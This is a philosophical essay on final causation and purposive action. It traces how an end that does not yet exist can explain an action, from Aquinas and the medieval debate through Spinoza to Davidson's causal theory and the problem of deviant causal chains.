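Aquinas thinks that God directs natural things to their ends as an archer directs arrows. In *The Tendency to Good and the Will*, a question from his *Disputed Questions on Truth*, he argues that nothing can direct itself to an end it does not know. Natural things regularly reach suitable ends without knowing them, so he concludes that someone must direct them.

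Aquinas thinks God directs a stone by giving it heaviness, so that it falls by itself, whereas an archer gives an arrow nothing of its own that would carry it to the target. Barnes (2012), in *Natural Final Causality and Providence in Aquinas*, argues that this is how Aquinas reconciles two seemingly conflicting claims. Natures work through principles of their own, and things without knowledge need direction from outside, which on Barnes's reading God provides by giving them those principles. Oliver likewise thinks Aquinas does not treat internal and external ends as opposed. Pasnau puts more weight on the break with Aristotle, who saw no need for outside guidance. These readings are compatible, since Aquinas keeps Aristotle's view that an acorn's own form makes it an oak but thinks someone's purpose must explain that form.

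He applies the same idea to clever animals. A hound chasing a stag comes to a crossroads, sniffs two of the roads, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing it, as though it had reasoned by elimination. Aquinas replies that a clock also moves in an orderly way without reasoning, because of its maker's skill, and that animals' orderly behavior likewise comes from God's skill. His evidence that animals do not reason is that all animals of one kind behave alike.

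Aquinas also argues from natural ends to God in the Fifth Way, the last of his five arguments for God's existence. Weigel (2024), in *Notes on Finality in Aquinas's Fifth Way*, points out that Aquinas states there, without support, that a thing lacking intelligence needs an intelligent director to tend to an end. *The Tendency to Good and the Will* gives a reason: whoever directs something must know where it is to go. But this reason applies only if someone really does direct natural things. If fire "intends" to heat only in the sense that it is inclined to heat, it is not clear why anyone has to direct it.

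So Aquinas seems to need two different notions of an end. The argument from indifference shows at most that every agent has an end in a weak sense, a definite effect to which it tends. The argument for God depends on a stronger sense, in which something has arranged the means to suit the result. He tries to connect the two by appealing to how well nature is arranged. Leaves, for example, grow where they protect the fruit, and do so too regularly for this to be chance. This is Aristotle's argument about teeth again, and modern biology answers it equally well here.

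### The will without the archer

An atheist could accept almost everything that Aquinas says about Ana and her medicine. He contrasts people with arrows because people move *themselves* to their ends. Ana knows what health is, sees that the medicine leads to it, and chooses the medicine for that reason. His accounts of intention, choice and voluntary action, and his classification of actions by their ends, rely on what she understands and wills, not on what God intends for her or on whether fire has an end.

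The theology matters more when we ask where willing starts. Choices concern means, so they must begin from an end that the person has not chosen, at least not in the same piece of reasoning. Aquinas thinks everyone's choices trace back to the good in general, or happiness, which people will by nature and cannot help willing. This is a natural inclination, like the heaviness of a stone, and he holds that God is the source of every such inclination. Without God, people would still be inclined to what seems good to them, but the inclination would need another explanation or have none. Some modern Thomists try to ground it in powers that are by nature directed at certain effects. Aquinas would also lose one of his reasons for thinking that everyone's choices trace back to the same end.

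He also holds that God, as the first mover of everything that moves, moves the will itself. Aquinas answers the objection that this would make Ana's choice no more her own than the arrow's flight is the arrow's. He says that a voluntary act has to come from a principle within the agent, but that this principle does not have to be the first cause. Someone who thought that Ana's willing had causes in her brain and upbringing could use the same reply.

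A philosopher can reject Spinoza's view that Ana's end is really an efficient cause without relying on theology. Spinoza would say that her desire for health caused her to swallow, and that "for the sake of health" adds nothing. Aquinas holds that ends are prior to efficient causes, and so calls the end "the cause of all causes." In *On the Principles of Nature*, he says that a doctor brings health about but does not make it an end, whereas health, as an end, makes the doctor act at all. This example does not mention God, but Spinoza could accept every fact in it and still say that the doctor's desire to heal made him act.

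## How can an end that does not yet exist explain an action?

When Ana leaves for the bakery, she has not bought any bread. Once she has bought it, she no longer needs to walk there. So the end of her walk does not exist at the time when it has to explain her walking. Around 1300 John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan who taught at Oxford and Paris, set out the problem as a dilemma. If an end exists, nobody is aiming at it, because ends are things not yet achieved. If it does not exist, it cannot cause anything, because "a non-being is the cause of nothing".

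An end can lie in the future even when a person seems to aim at something they already have. Suppose Ana recovers and keeps taking her medicine to stay well. She is taking it for the sake of her health next month, which does not exist yet, rather than the health she has this morning.

The quickest answer is that Ana's thought of buying bread exists now and makes her walk. Pasnau (2001), in *Intentionality and Final Causes*, calls this the concessive approach because it concedes that the end itself is not a cause. Most people today would find it obvious. On Pasnau's account, most medieval philosophers before John Buridan rejected it. They held that the end itself is a cause but disagreed about how it could be one.

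### The loaf in Ana's mind

Aquinas answers that an end comes last in execution but first in the agent's thoughts, which could easily be read as a short statement of the concessive approach. Pasnau thinks it is not, because Aquinas goes on to call the end itself a principle of what people do, and elsewhere a cause, though he grants that it does not exist until the agent has acted. Pasnau is probably right about what Aquinas meant, but Aquinas does not explain how a loaf can be in Ana's thoughts beyond her having a thought about a loaf.

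Two centuries earlier, Avicenna had tried to explain this by distinguishing two ways an end can exist, in reality and in the soul. He held that an end is a cause only as it exists in the soul. When someone goes out to meet a friend, the meeting does not yet exist in the street, but it exists in that person's mind. The meeting as it exists in the mind is the cause of all the other causes, which bring about the meeting in the street. So an end can be a cause of its own coming into existence.

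Avicenna's account differs from the concessive approach only because he thought that the mind contains the form of the thing it thinks about, so that the meeting in the mind and the meeting in the street are in some sense the same thing. He did not accept Aristotle's claim that the soul becomes what it understands, because he argued that whatever loses one form and takes on another is no longer the thing it was. By the end of the thirteenth century, philosophers in Paris and Oxford regularly cited Avicenna's discussion as the classic text on final causes.

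Scotus defended the same view using his own theory of thought. When someone thinks of a rose, he said, the rose has "objective existence" in the intellect. He meant that it exists as the object of a thought, although the phrase now suggests existence apart from any mind. He insisted that existence in thought is real existence. He could then answer both halves of the dilemma. The end can be a cause because it exists in thought, and people can still aim at it because it does not exist in the outside world.

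But Ana does not want the loaf that is in her mind. She already has that one, so if it were her end she would have had no need to go out. Poręba (2024), in *From Teleology to Backward Causation*, objects more generally that theories that explain purposes by a designer's mind rely on the mind's ability to be about things without explaining that ability. This is not quite fair to Scotus, who did offer a theory of how thoughts have objects. But his answer to the dilemma depends on that theory, and few philosophers now believe that a rose exists a second time in the mind of someone who thinks about it.

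### The health outside the soul

Averroes, a twelfth-century Andalusian philosopher, assigned these causal roles differently. Suppose a man wants to go to the public bath. According to Averroes, the bath in his mind is an efficient cause because it produces his desire and sets him moving, while the bath in the town is his end.

Early in the fourteenth century, William of Ockham took the same side. He argued that someone who walks for the sake of health loves health as it is outside the soul, and that nobody goes for walks or gives up rich food for the sake of an idea of health. Pasnau suggests that a change in his view of thought also influenced him. In his earliest writings, Ockham thought that the mind contains made-up counterparts of the things it thinks about, such as the castle a builder imagines before building it. He later ridiculed this as a "little world of objective entities" and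 held that an act of thinking can represent outside things directly, which left no mental castle to serve as the builder's end.

This brings back the original problem, since the health outside the soul does not exist yet. Ockham replied that something that does not exist can be a cause if someone loves or desires it, and people do love and desire such things. For an end to move someone is just for that person to love it and act for its sake. Nothing passes from the end to the person, so Ockham called the movement metaphorical, as Aristotle had.

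He compared loving an end with thinking about something. Thinking of a rose as it would be outside the mind does not imply that there is such a rose, and thinking of Homer does not imply that Homer exists. Pasnau builds on this comparison. We fear the future and want things from it, so it seems no more mysterious that the future should motivate us. Insisting that only my idea of the future can motivate me seems as misguided as insisting that I can think only about my idea of Homer.

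But Ockham also wrote that a cause is something whose presence brings about the effect and whose absence removes it. He applied this test to final causes too, and Pasnau finds it unclear how a final cause could pass it. Ana's purchase of the bread fails the test, because she walks down the street in the same way whether the bakery turns out to be open or closed. Her walk does depend on her wanting bread. Ockham's amendment also suggests that the desire is the cause. If a non-existent thing can move people only when someone loves it, then the love alone seems to move them.

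Francisco Suárez, a Spanish Jesuit writing in the late sixteenth century, tried to give the mind a smaller role. He reported that many people took Avicenna and Aquinas to hold that an end moves us through the existence it has in our knowledge. Suárez thought this was wrong about Aquinas, and held that the end moves us through its real existence. On his view, our knowledge is only a necessary condition, which brings the end near to us. Similarly, fire burns wood only when the wood is near, but the nearness does not burn it. Suárez is right that Ana goes out for bread and not for the thought of bread. But a fire must exist before it can be near anything, and Ana's purchase does not yet exist, so his account does not remove the difficulty.

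In his later survey of medieval teleology, Pasnau concludes that the dispute between Avicenna and Averroes is mainly verbal. Both agree that the bather wants the real bath and gets there by thinking of it and desiring it. They disagree about whether to call the real bath or the bath as he thinks of it the final cause. Pasnau seems right about these two, and may be right about Ockham. But Buridan disagreed more deeply, since he denied that the bath is a cause at all.

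### Why the old woman goes to mass

John Buridan, who taught in Paris a generation after Ockham, begins with the way everyone talks. If you ask an old woman why she is going to church or to the market, she will say that it is for the sake of hearing mass or buying a tunic, and a student will say that he goes to school for the sake of learning. Buridan thought that nature makes us all speak like this, and that we should not completely dismiss a belief that everybody shares.

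But he also held that "that which is nothing is the cause of nothing". His example is a physician who wants to heal Socrates:

1. An effect depends on its cause.
2. The physician's desire to heal Socrates does not depend on Socrates' future health, because that health is nothing yet, and because it may be impossible to heal him.
3. So Socrates' future health does not cause the physician's desire.

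Buridan concludes that we should reinterpret the old woman's statement that she is going for the sake of mass. On his reading, she wants to hear mass, and this desire makes her go.

Buridan kept one kind of final cause. He distinguished the thing that someone acts to bring about from the person for whose sake they act. A man who builds a house acts to bring about the house, which is an effect of the building work and comes after it. But he builds it for himself, and he already exists, so Buridan could count him as a cause. God, for whose sake Buridan thought everything happens, also already exists.

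Historians differ in how they describe what remains of final causality in Buridan. Lagerlund (2023), in *Buridan's Radical View of Final Causality and Its Influence*, argues that although Buridan kept using the word "end", he gave final causes no explanatory role in nature. Åkerlund, in *Models of Finality*, stresses that Buridan still accepted one special kind of final cause, involving rational agents. These views are compatible, as Buridan's remarks about swallows show. He thought that a swallow building its nest knows no more about its future chicks than a tree knows about its fruit. The swallow's nature, the heavenly bodies and God make it build. We mention the chicks because we know about them, whereas the real causes are hard to discover.

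Åkerlund points out a gap in Buridan's theory. A physician might set out to heal a patient who does not exist, perhaps because of a mistaken report that someone is ill in the next village. He would act just as he would for a real patient, but nobody exists for whose sake he acts, and by Buridan's own rule what is nothing causes nothing. If we say instead that the physician's idea of a patient moves him, it is hard to see why a real patient should count as a cause in the ordinary case, when the physician would have the same idea.

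Another difficulty is that "I want to hear mass" still mentions the mass. The woman's desire differs from a desire to buy a tunic only because of what she desires. So Buridan removed the mass from the list of causes but kept it in his description of one of them. He could reasonably have answered that this is harmless, since we often describe people as wanting things that don't exist.

### Appetite as an efficient cause

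In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes and Spinoza took the same step as Buridan on ordinary ends, but without his exceptions. Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, quotes a passage of Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) that mocks the scholastics for saying that heavy things sink because of an "endeavour to be below", as if stones had desires or could tell where they were going. In *De Corpore* (1655), Hobbes allowed final causes only in beings that have sense and will, and said even these are really efficient causes. He took the will to be the last appetite before acting. On this view, when a man builds himself a house, the house does not also need to be a final cause of the building, because his appetite for it is enough to explain why he builds.

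Spinoza explains why people build houses in much the same way, and he also rejected the last of Buridan's exceptions. Buridan had worried that God could not act for the sake of creatures, and solved the problem by making God the end of everything. Spinoza argued that God does not act for ends at all, because a God who did would want something he lacked.

In the appendix to the first part of the *Ethics*, Spinoza objects that the doctrine of final causes "turns Nature completely upside down". Suppose a stone falls from a roof and kills a man. If it fell in order to kill him, then his death, which came afterwards, caused the stone to fall.

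Jonathan Bennett argues in *A Study of Spinoza's Ethics* (1984) that Spinoza denied both that future events cause present ones and that our present thoughts about the future explain what we do. If Spinoza had denied only the first claim, Bennett says, the appendix would be "a noisy assault on a minuscule target", because nobody could seriously believe that claim.

Pasnau replies that the target was not minuscule, since medieval philosophers widely agreed that ends which do not yet exist can be causes. Ockham, who was usually sparing in what he accepted, defended this more energetically than anyone. The appendix supports Pasnau. Spinoza allows there that people act for ends, says nothing against the view that thoughts of an end can move them, and relies on that view in his own account of house-building. Bennett has to draw on other parts of the *Ethics* to rule such explanations out. His defenders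 could still say that in Spinoza's example the desire moves the man and what the desire is about plays no further part in causing the action. But that raises the question of how desires cause actions, which Spinoza does not address in the appendix. The question returned in the twentieth century, when Davidson revived the idea that desires cause actions in the ordinary sense of "cause".

### Can the future cause the present?

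Some modern philosophers are more willing than Buridan was to accept that an effect can come before its cause. This is called backward causation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* distinguishes it from time travel, which also involves a causal loop. If backward causation is possible, one could say that Ana's purchase of the bread causes her earlier walk. Kodaj sees why this is tempting, since if causes explain their effects, it would follow that goals explain the actions that lead to them.

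He rejects the idea because of an argument that he takes from John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan (2006):

1. An event that never happens cannot cause anything.
2. So if ends were backward causes, everything done for an end would reach that end.
3. But people and living things often fail to reach their ends.
4. So ends are not backward causes.

Kodaj's example is a foetus that dies in an accident, which assumes that foetuses develop for an end. Ana's walk to the closed bakery makes the same point without that assumption. It also casts doubt on whether the end explains the action even when the action succeeds, since her purpose explains her walk just as well when the bakery is closed as when it is open. In *Final causation*, Pruss (2015) similarly argues that an activity is no less explicable when something prevents its end, although there is then no end to explain it.

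One might say instead that the cause of Ana's walk is a merely possible purchase, one she makes in some world where the bakery is open. Kodaj answers that merely possible things have no causal powers. He adds that if Ana is heading for something, this should be a fact about her, not about some other world.

Poręba disagrees, holding that purposes do require backward causation in a deterministic framework. He has a fair point against anyone who thinks that mentioning the mind is enough to solve the problem. But backward causation does not explain how a mind can be directed at something either, and he would still need to explain actions that fail to achieve their ends.

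Hawthorne and Nolan also describe a kind of final causation in which nothing has to act from the future. They imagine a rock, unlike any real one, whose end is the centre of the earth. At every moment it takes whichever available path will bring it towards the centre fastest over the next short stretch. The end is part of the description of how the rock tends to move now, and the rock can have this tendency even if it never reaches the centre.

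Kodaj's counterexample is a stone that follows the same rule but every five seconds jumps nearly all the remaining distance to the moon. The model implies that the stone's end between jumps is the centre of the earth, though it is obviously on its way to the moon. Such a stone is physically impossible, but Kodaj thinks a definition of goal-directedness should cover impossible stones too. The model would also need changes to fit Ana, who may take the longer way because it is prettier. Still, it is sensible to think that something can have a tendency now towards a state that does not exist, and this is close to what Aristotle said about acorns.

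### Health in general

Pasnau offers another reply to Buridan's argument about the physician. The argument assumes that the end is a particular future event, Socrates' recovery, but the end may instead be health in general, an abstract ideal. The physician's desire does not depend on whether Socrates recovers, but it does depend on her understanding what health is and being moved by it. So on this proposal a final cause can pass Buridan's test.

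The proposal also helps explain the actions of people who have nobody in particular in mind. A doctor who discovers a cure in order to save lives may save Socrates without having heard of him. Buridan, who had noticed this sort of case, thought it absurd that an intention concerning human beings should depend on every human being who ever was or will be. Pasnau suggests that it need only depend on an abstract idea, and he finds a hint of this in Avicenna, who held that what it is to be a human being does not depend on whether anyone exists in reality or in the soul.

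Pasnau himself doubts that the benefit justifies believing in abstract ideals that can move people. Ockham could not have accepted such ideals, since he thought that only particular things exist. Ends usually concern types of thing, but Pruss suspects that only particular things and events can explain anything, which would rule out explanations that appeal to an ideal of health.

A simpler objection is that the ideal of health, if it exists at all, exists already, so it cannot be what the physician is trying to bring about. She is trying to make *Socrates* healthy. Two physicians may understand health equally well even though only one of them gets up in the night to treat him. To explain the difference, we have to mention what the one who does wants for Socrates.

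### Oedipus and Jocasta

Suppose someone finds Mr Smith on his roof at midnight in his pyjamas. If he is sleepwalking, we can explain this by the state of his brain alone. If he is awake and chose to climb up, we also want to know his aim, which is to chase his wife's lover. The example comes from Klima (2023), in *Teleology, Intentionality, Naturalism*, who argues that we cannot explain voluntary actions without their ends, because the end determines the choice.

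Klima then sets out a naturalist's objection. The end is either the result of the action or some representation of that result in the agent's mind. If it is the result, then a later state of affairs determines an earlier one. If it is a representation, there are three possibilities:

- It is a purely mental object, a figment. Figments cannot do anything, which is why we can tell a frightened child that the bogeyman won't hurt him.
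- It is a purely spiritual act. It is doubtful that there are such acts, and nobody knows how one could move a body.
- It is a state of the body. Then ordinary science can deal with it, and we do not need a special theory of ends.

Klima first replies that ends are not efficient causes. An efficient cause has to exist in order to act, but it does not follow that an end does. Ockham had made much the same point, which by itself leaves open what ends are.

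Klima also explains what makes something an end. When he pours water into a glass to drink it, the water drives out the air. Driving out the air is a mere result, like the wear on Ana's shoes, but it could be his goal if he were pouring the water for a chemistry experiment. So we can tell goals from other results only by what the agent intends, as the agent conceives it. Klima calls this the intentional object of the agent's decision. He thinks that without intentional objects we could not distinguish voluntary from involuntary acts, and law and morality depend on that distinction.

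The intentional object of an action can differ from its result even when the two are the same event. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, and he did. Because Jocasta was his mother, he married his mother in the same wedding, which he had long tried to avoid. If his end had been the event he brought about, then marrying his mother would have been his end too. This is awkward for Ockham and Suárez, because the real wedding, outside the soul, was a wedding to his mother. They can say that it moved Oedipus only as he conceived of it. But then his conception does more than bring the end near to him, because it helps to settle what his end was.

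A naturalist may accept all this and say that Oedipus's conception of Jocasta was a state of his brain. Klima answers that a concept's identity depends on what it represents, while a brain state's does not. A bilingual person can think the same thing in two languages, presumably with different brain processes. Nobody can tell what is stored on a hard drive from its magnetic patterns without knowing the code. Even if every thought is a brain state, Klima says, we could not read people's intentions off brain scans, and a real reduction of thoughts to brain states would have to let us do so.

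This is a good argument against replacing talk of ends with talk of neurons, but it has less force against Buridan, who explained actions by desires and described the desires by their objects. A pattern on a hard drive can make a printer print a letter whether or not anyone can decode the pattern. Similarly, a desire to hear mass could make a woman walk to church even if no scan could reveal what the desire was for. Klima does not rule this out, since he allows that mental states may be states of the brain. Buridan's account also doesn't threaten the distinction between voluntary and involuntary acts, because it still refers to what people want and how they conceive of it.

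Buridan and Klima could therefore agree that Oedipus married because he wanted Jocasta as his wife. Klima would add that having her as his wife determined his choice, in the special way that ends do. Buridan would reply that it could not have done so, because she was not yet his wife on the morning of the wedding and something that does not exist cannot determine anything.

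## Can beliefs and desires explain an action as its ordinary causes?

Buridan thought that wanting to hear mass makes the old woman go to church, and Spinoza thought that a man's desire for a house makes him build one. Causalism is the modern version of their view. It holds that an action is intentional, and that the agent's reasons explain it, because mental states cause it in the right way. Causalists hope to account for purposes without final causes. On their account, Ana walks in order to buy bread because her desire for bread makes her walk. The desire exists before she sets out, so it can cause her to walk even though she has not yet bought the bread.

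Today causalism is the most widely held theory of intentional action, but in the 1950s many English-speaking philosophers thought it was confused. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many of Davidson's contemporaries denied that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" cites the decision as a cause of the kneeling.

### Melden's driver

The philosopher A. I. Melden, whom Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work had influenced, gave a well-known argument for that denial in 1961. His example is a driver who raises an arm to signal a turn. Suppose that a desire to signal caused the arm to go up. Melden took causes to be as David Hume had described them, events that are distinct from their effects and that we connect with them only through experience. He then argued roughly as follows:

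1. If a desire is a cause in Hume's sense, we must be able to describe it without mentioning the action it causes or the thing desired.
2. We cannot describe a desire without saying what it is a desire for.
3. So a desire is not a cause in Hume's sense.

According to the logical connection argument, desires and actions are connected in meaning. Melden thought this argument showed that the tradition from Hobbes on was confused in treating wanting as an inner event that sets the body moving.

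Davidson replied that Melden had confused events with descriptions of them. Two events can be distinct even though we describe one by mentioning the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a sunburn. Nothing counts as a sunburn unless exposure to the sun caused it, so the meaning of "sunburn" involves the sun, but the exposure and the burn are still two things, and one causes the other. Davidson pointed out that we can describe any cause by mentioning its effect. If A caused B, we can describe A as "the cause of B", and it is trivially true that the cause of B caused B. Annette Baier had made a similar criticism of Melden a year before Davidson.

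This reply defeats the argument as Melden stated it. We may have to mention signalling to say which desire the driver has, but it does not follow that the desire and the signalling are one event. One might still worry that "he signalled because he wanted to signal" tells us very little, like "the sugar dissolved because it was soluble." Davidson answered that a desire shows itself in more ways than solubility does. Someone who wants to turn on the light may also feel impatient in the dark or ask where the switch is, so we learn something when we learn that this desire caused a particular movement of the hand.

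The argument still has defenders. *Reviving the Logical Connection Argument* (1977) distinguishes four classical versions of it, concedes that some objections to them are strong, and offers a new version. The paper grants that causalists could avoid the new argument by modifying their theory, but argues that they could then never gather evidence for the modified theory. This is a much milder objection than Melden's, since a theory may be true even if no one can gather evidence for it.

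Melden also argued that an inner event could at most explain why the driver's arm went up, a bodily movement, and not why he *raised* it, an action. A causalist can answer that an arm's going up is a case of raising it when the right desires and beliefs cause it, much as a burn is a sunburn when the sun causes it. But this answer works only if the causalist can say which desires and beliefs are the right ones and how they must cause the movement.

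### The reason Ana had and the reason she acted on

In his 1963 paper Davidson called the mental states that explain an action its "primary reason". A primary reason consists of a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that the action is of that kind. The pro attitude may be a desire, a sense of duty, a taste or a passing whim. In Davidson's extreme case, a man has a yen all his life to drink a can of paint but never thinks it worth doing, even when he gives in. Ana has a pro attitude towards getting bread, and she believes that walking to the bakery is a way of getting it.

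A primary reason explains an action only under a certain description. In Davidson's light-switch example, wanting light explains why the man flipped the switch but not why he alerted the burglar. Davidson therefore required that the agent believe that the action, under that description, has the feature the agent favours.

Davidson made two claims about primary reasons. The first is that we understand how any reason explains an action once we see, at least in outline, what the primary reason was. The second is that the primary reason is the action's cause. Most of his opponents could accept something like the first claim, since they agreed that citing a reason shows what the agent saw in the action. Many thought that explaining the action required nothing more.

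Davidson thought that this left out the word "because". Larry's desire for cream soda counts in favour of his trip to the barber, just as his desire for a haircut does, but it does not explain the trip. On Davidson's theory, the haircut is Larry's reason because his desire for it made him go. Löhrer (2016), in *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, discusses an example of Alfred Mele's in which the two reasons differ more. Al has an open morning and wants to mow his lawn this week. He also wants revenge on the neighbour whose mower woke him at dawn. He mows the lawn for only one of these reasons, and we would judge him differently depending on which it was.

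"Davidson's challenge" to non-causalists is to say what makes one of these the reason Al acted on, if not that it caused him to act. Davidson thought people could be mistaken about which reason they acted on. In one of his examples, you are poisoning Charles and want to save him pain, but you also want him out of the way. You may sincerely believe that you are acting out of mercy when the other motive made you do it. Such a mistake is easy to understand if motives are causes, since we can be wrong about causes.

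Davidson's challenge is good evidence for causalism but does not prove it. Löhrer calls the result a stalemate, because a non-causalist can say that Al's mowing was simply directed at one end and not the other, and that this fact is as basic as the causal fact that causalists cite. Several non-causalists have developed such answers. Löhrer also complains that causalism falls short of what it promises, since it implies that *some* cause corresponds to Al's reason but doesn't identify that reason. This objection seems less serious, because Davidson asked what makes it true that Al mowed for revenge, and a theory can answer that without helping Al's neighbour find out why he mowed.

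Davidson's opponents also objected that causes require laws, and that there is no law that people who want a haircut go to the barber. Davidson agreed that there are no strict laws of this kind, but he thought a cause and its effect only have to fall under a law under *some* description. Suppose that a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law that connects events on page 5 with events on page 13. The law that covers them might instead describe them in terms of air pressure and wind speed. Similarly, he thought, Larry's desire and his walk may fall under a law of physics or neurology that is not stated in terms of haircuts.

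### The climber and the wild pigs

In 1973 Davidson described a case that seems to refute the simple version of his own theory. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the other man falls.

The climber has a desire and a belief that would make sense of letting go, and together they cause his hands to open. But he does not let go intentionally, or in order to be rid of the weight. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, in which the right mental states cause the right movement, but in a way that leaves it unintentional.

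Davidson took another case from Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at someone he wants to kill and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Unlike the climber, the gunman has done something intentionally, because he fired the gun on purpose. But it is doubtful that he killed his victim intentionally, although he wanted to kill him, tried to, and caused his death by trying. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers call the climber's case "primary" deviance and the gunman's "secondary" deviance.

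These examples are also awkward for the causalist account of ends. *An Action-Plan Interpretation of Purposive Explanations of Actions* (Alston 1986) discusses a man who believes that he will inherit a fortune if he kills his uncle. His desire for the money agitates him so much that he drives badly and runs his uncle over by accident. If "he did it in order to inherit" meant only that he wanted to inherit, believed that killing his uncle would achieve this, and killed him as a result, then it would be true of this man, even though he killed his uncle for no purpose.

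Putting another mental state between the reason and the movement does not help. If the climber's desire first had to produce a desire to loosen his hold, that second desire might unnerve him just as much. An intention can have the same effect. In *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, Barry (2009) imagines Robyn, who intends to wave her hand so that her cat will leave the windowsill. She knows that the cat lashes out when anyone makes it do something, and thinking about her intention makes her so nervous that her hand shakes. The cat sees the shaking hand and jumps down. Robyn intended to wave, and her intention caused her hand to move, but she did not wave it.

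So a causalist who wants a full definition of acting for an end has to say more about how beliefs and desires must cause the action. Several philosophers have tried, and we can ask whether each proposal explains what acting for an end is or already assumes it.

### Does the intention have to be the nearest cause?

According to the encyclopedia, Mele proposes that forming an intention to do something must be the *proximate* cause of doing it, with nothing coming between them. In Robyn's case, nervousness comes between the intention and the movement, so the movement does not count as intentional.

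But nerve signals and muscle contractions always come between an intention and the hand's movement, so the proposal has to be about how an action starts in the brain. Löhrer describes Mele's thought experiment about "Promethean agents", whose brains contain an implanted device that lets signals reach the muscles only if they come from an intention, and not from nervousness. The climber's accident could not happen to such an agent.

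Löhrer objects that this makes the concept of action too narrow, because nervousness is often part of doing something well. A sprinter's intention to run her fastest may excite her, and she may need that excitement to succeed. Mele could answer that excitement may help as long as the intention also sends its own signal to the muscles.

It is harder to say which signals belong to the intention itself. We might say they are the ones that travel by the usual route. If "usual" means "most frequent", then a person whose hands nearly always moved because of nervousness would be acting whenever their hands shook. If it means the route whose *job* is to carry out intentions, we have described part of the brain by what it is for. This would be an organ's function rather than one of Ana's purposes, and biology may be able to explain it, but a causalist who relies on it still uses one kind of end to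 explain another. A list of the actual nerve pathways would avoid this, but it would explain only how human beings act, without telling us what acting is.

### Sensitivity to the circumstances

Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith have each proposed that an intentional movement must be sensitive to the circumstances. The climber's movement was not sensitive in this way. If the rope had been stickier, his hands would not have opened further to compensate. If he had noticed that a safety latch fastened the rope to his hips, so that letting go would achieve nothing, his grip would still have loosened. Someone who let go on purpose would have responded to both the stickiness and the latch.

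This proposal explains well what is wrong with the climber's case. It also avoids the word "purpose", since it describes only how a person would move if things were different. But the climber's trembling is sensitive to some changes too, since a heavier companion might have frightened him more. The proposal has to pick out sensitivity to the changes that matter, which here are those that affect whether the movement will rid him of the weight. So we have to mention the climber's end to say which changes count.

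A causalist can reply that this is harmless, because the end enters the account only as what the climber wants. Given his desire and his beliefs, we can work out which changes affect whether he will get what he wants, and then ask whether his hands would respond to those changes. I think this is a good reply, provided we can understand wanting something without already understanding acting for an end.

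Another difficulty is that the sensitivity may belong to someone else. Philosophers have imagined a neurologist who reads a patient's intentions from a scan and moves the patient's limbs with electrodes, correcting for every obstacle. The limbs would do what the patient wanted in many different circumstances, but many people would say that the neurologist was moving them. We could require that the *patient* make the corrections, but making a correction is itself an action, which is what the theory was supposed to define.

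### Guidance during the act

Harry Frankfurt thought that the trouble came from looking only at what happens before an action. In his view, a movement is an action because the agent guides it while it goes on. Kieran Setiya similarly writes that when someone acts intentionally, the desire "not only causes but continues to guide behaviour towards its object". The climber's desire started a movement and then had no further control over it.

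Alston reached a similar view from a different worry. When he tells someone that he is opening the window to get some fresh air, he seems to be saying what he is up to now, not how his action came about. So he suggested that an explanation by purposes cites something that influences the action while it is happening. A person baking a cake or mowing a lawn, for example, keeps track of how it is going and makes corrections. The intention is still a kind of efficient cause, but it operates throughout the action instead of only preceding it.

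Setiya's phrase "towards its object" is the language of ends. A causalist could try to replace it with a description of feedback. Ana has an idea of where she wants to be and perceives where she is, and the difference between the two causes her to change direction until they match. A guided missile works in much the same way, and an engineer can explain every step by efficient causes.

Feedback fits a walk to the bakery better than very quick actions. Flicking a switch is over before the person can correct anything, so guidance here can only mean that they *would* have made corrections if there had been time and need, which is the sensitivity proposal again.

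It is also unclear whether guidance by a mental state is always guidance by the person. Barry discusses David Velleman's story of meeting an old friend to settle a minor difference. Velleman gets increasingly angry at his friend's offhand remarks, and they part for good. Later he realises that old grievances had hardened into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had sharpened his words throughout the conversation. But he doubts that he carried it out himself. Barry suggests that Velleman had lost the control over himself that intentional action requires. One could also say that he ended the friendship on purpose without admitting it to himself. Either way, the fact that a mental state steered his behaviour does not settle whether he guided it himself.

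### Matching the plan

This does not yet deal with the gunman, who had perfect control of his trigger finger. Mele and Paul Moser require that the result come about roughly as the agent planned. The gunman's case doesn't meet this requirement, because he planned to kill his victim with a bullet and pigs killed him instead. David Armstrong had already suggested something similar, that the events must follow the steps of the agent's practical reasoning. Davidson was not sure whether this approach could solve the gunman's case, but he did not rule it out.

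A plan is a series of steps towards an end, so this proposal explicitly uses the idea of an end. But the causalist can again explain the end in terms of the agent's mental states. The gunman wants his victim dead and believes that pulling the trigger will fire a bullet that will kill him, and these states are only a desire and some beliefs about causes.

The main difficulty is saying how closely events must match the agent's plan. A gunman who aims at his victim's heart but hits the neck still kills him intentionally. And some plans are so sketchy that almost anything fits them. Barry describes Andy, a terrible basketball player who believes that he can make a free throw by hurling the ball wildly into the air. The ball veers off to the right, and an onlooker laughs so hard that he falls onto a switch, turning on a fan that blows the ball into the hoop. Andy planned to throw the ball and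 have it go in, and it did, but he did not score intentionally.

Appealing to plans does not solve the climber case either. If he had a plan, it was that he would loosen his hold and the other man would fall, and this is what happened. We can learn something about the result from its match with the plan only once we know that the plan's first step was an action.

Other philosophers have turned to psychology for the missing conditions, proposing for instance that in deviant cases the agent is not paying the right sort of attention, or that fine muscle control fails. According to the encyclopedia, there is no agreed solution.

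### Davidson's despair

In a 1963 footnote, Davidson looked forward to a statement of sufficient conditions for intentional action. Ten years later he wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if they are to rationalise it.

Part of his reason was that a complete list of conditions would amount to a law that whenever a person has certain desires and beliefs, and certain other conditions hold, the person acts. But someone can want a thing, know the best way to get it, and fail to connect the two. We could add that the desire must be stronger than any competing one, but often the only sign that a desire is the strongest is that the person acted on it. If we replaced these conditions with precise physical ones, we might make some progress towards a science of behaviour, but we would no longer be explaining what we mean by "intentional". He thought we say that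 a desire *caused* an action because we lack the detailed law, and he called mention of causality "a cloak for ignorance".

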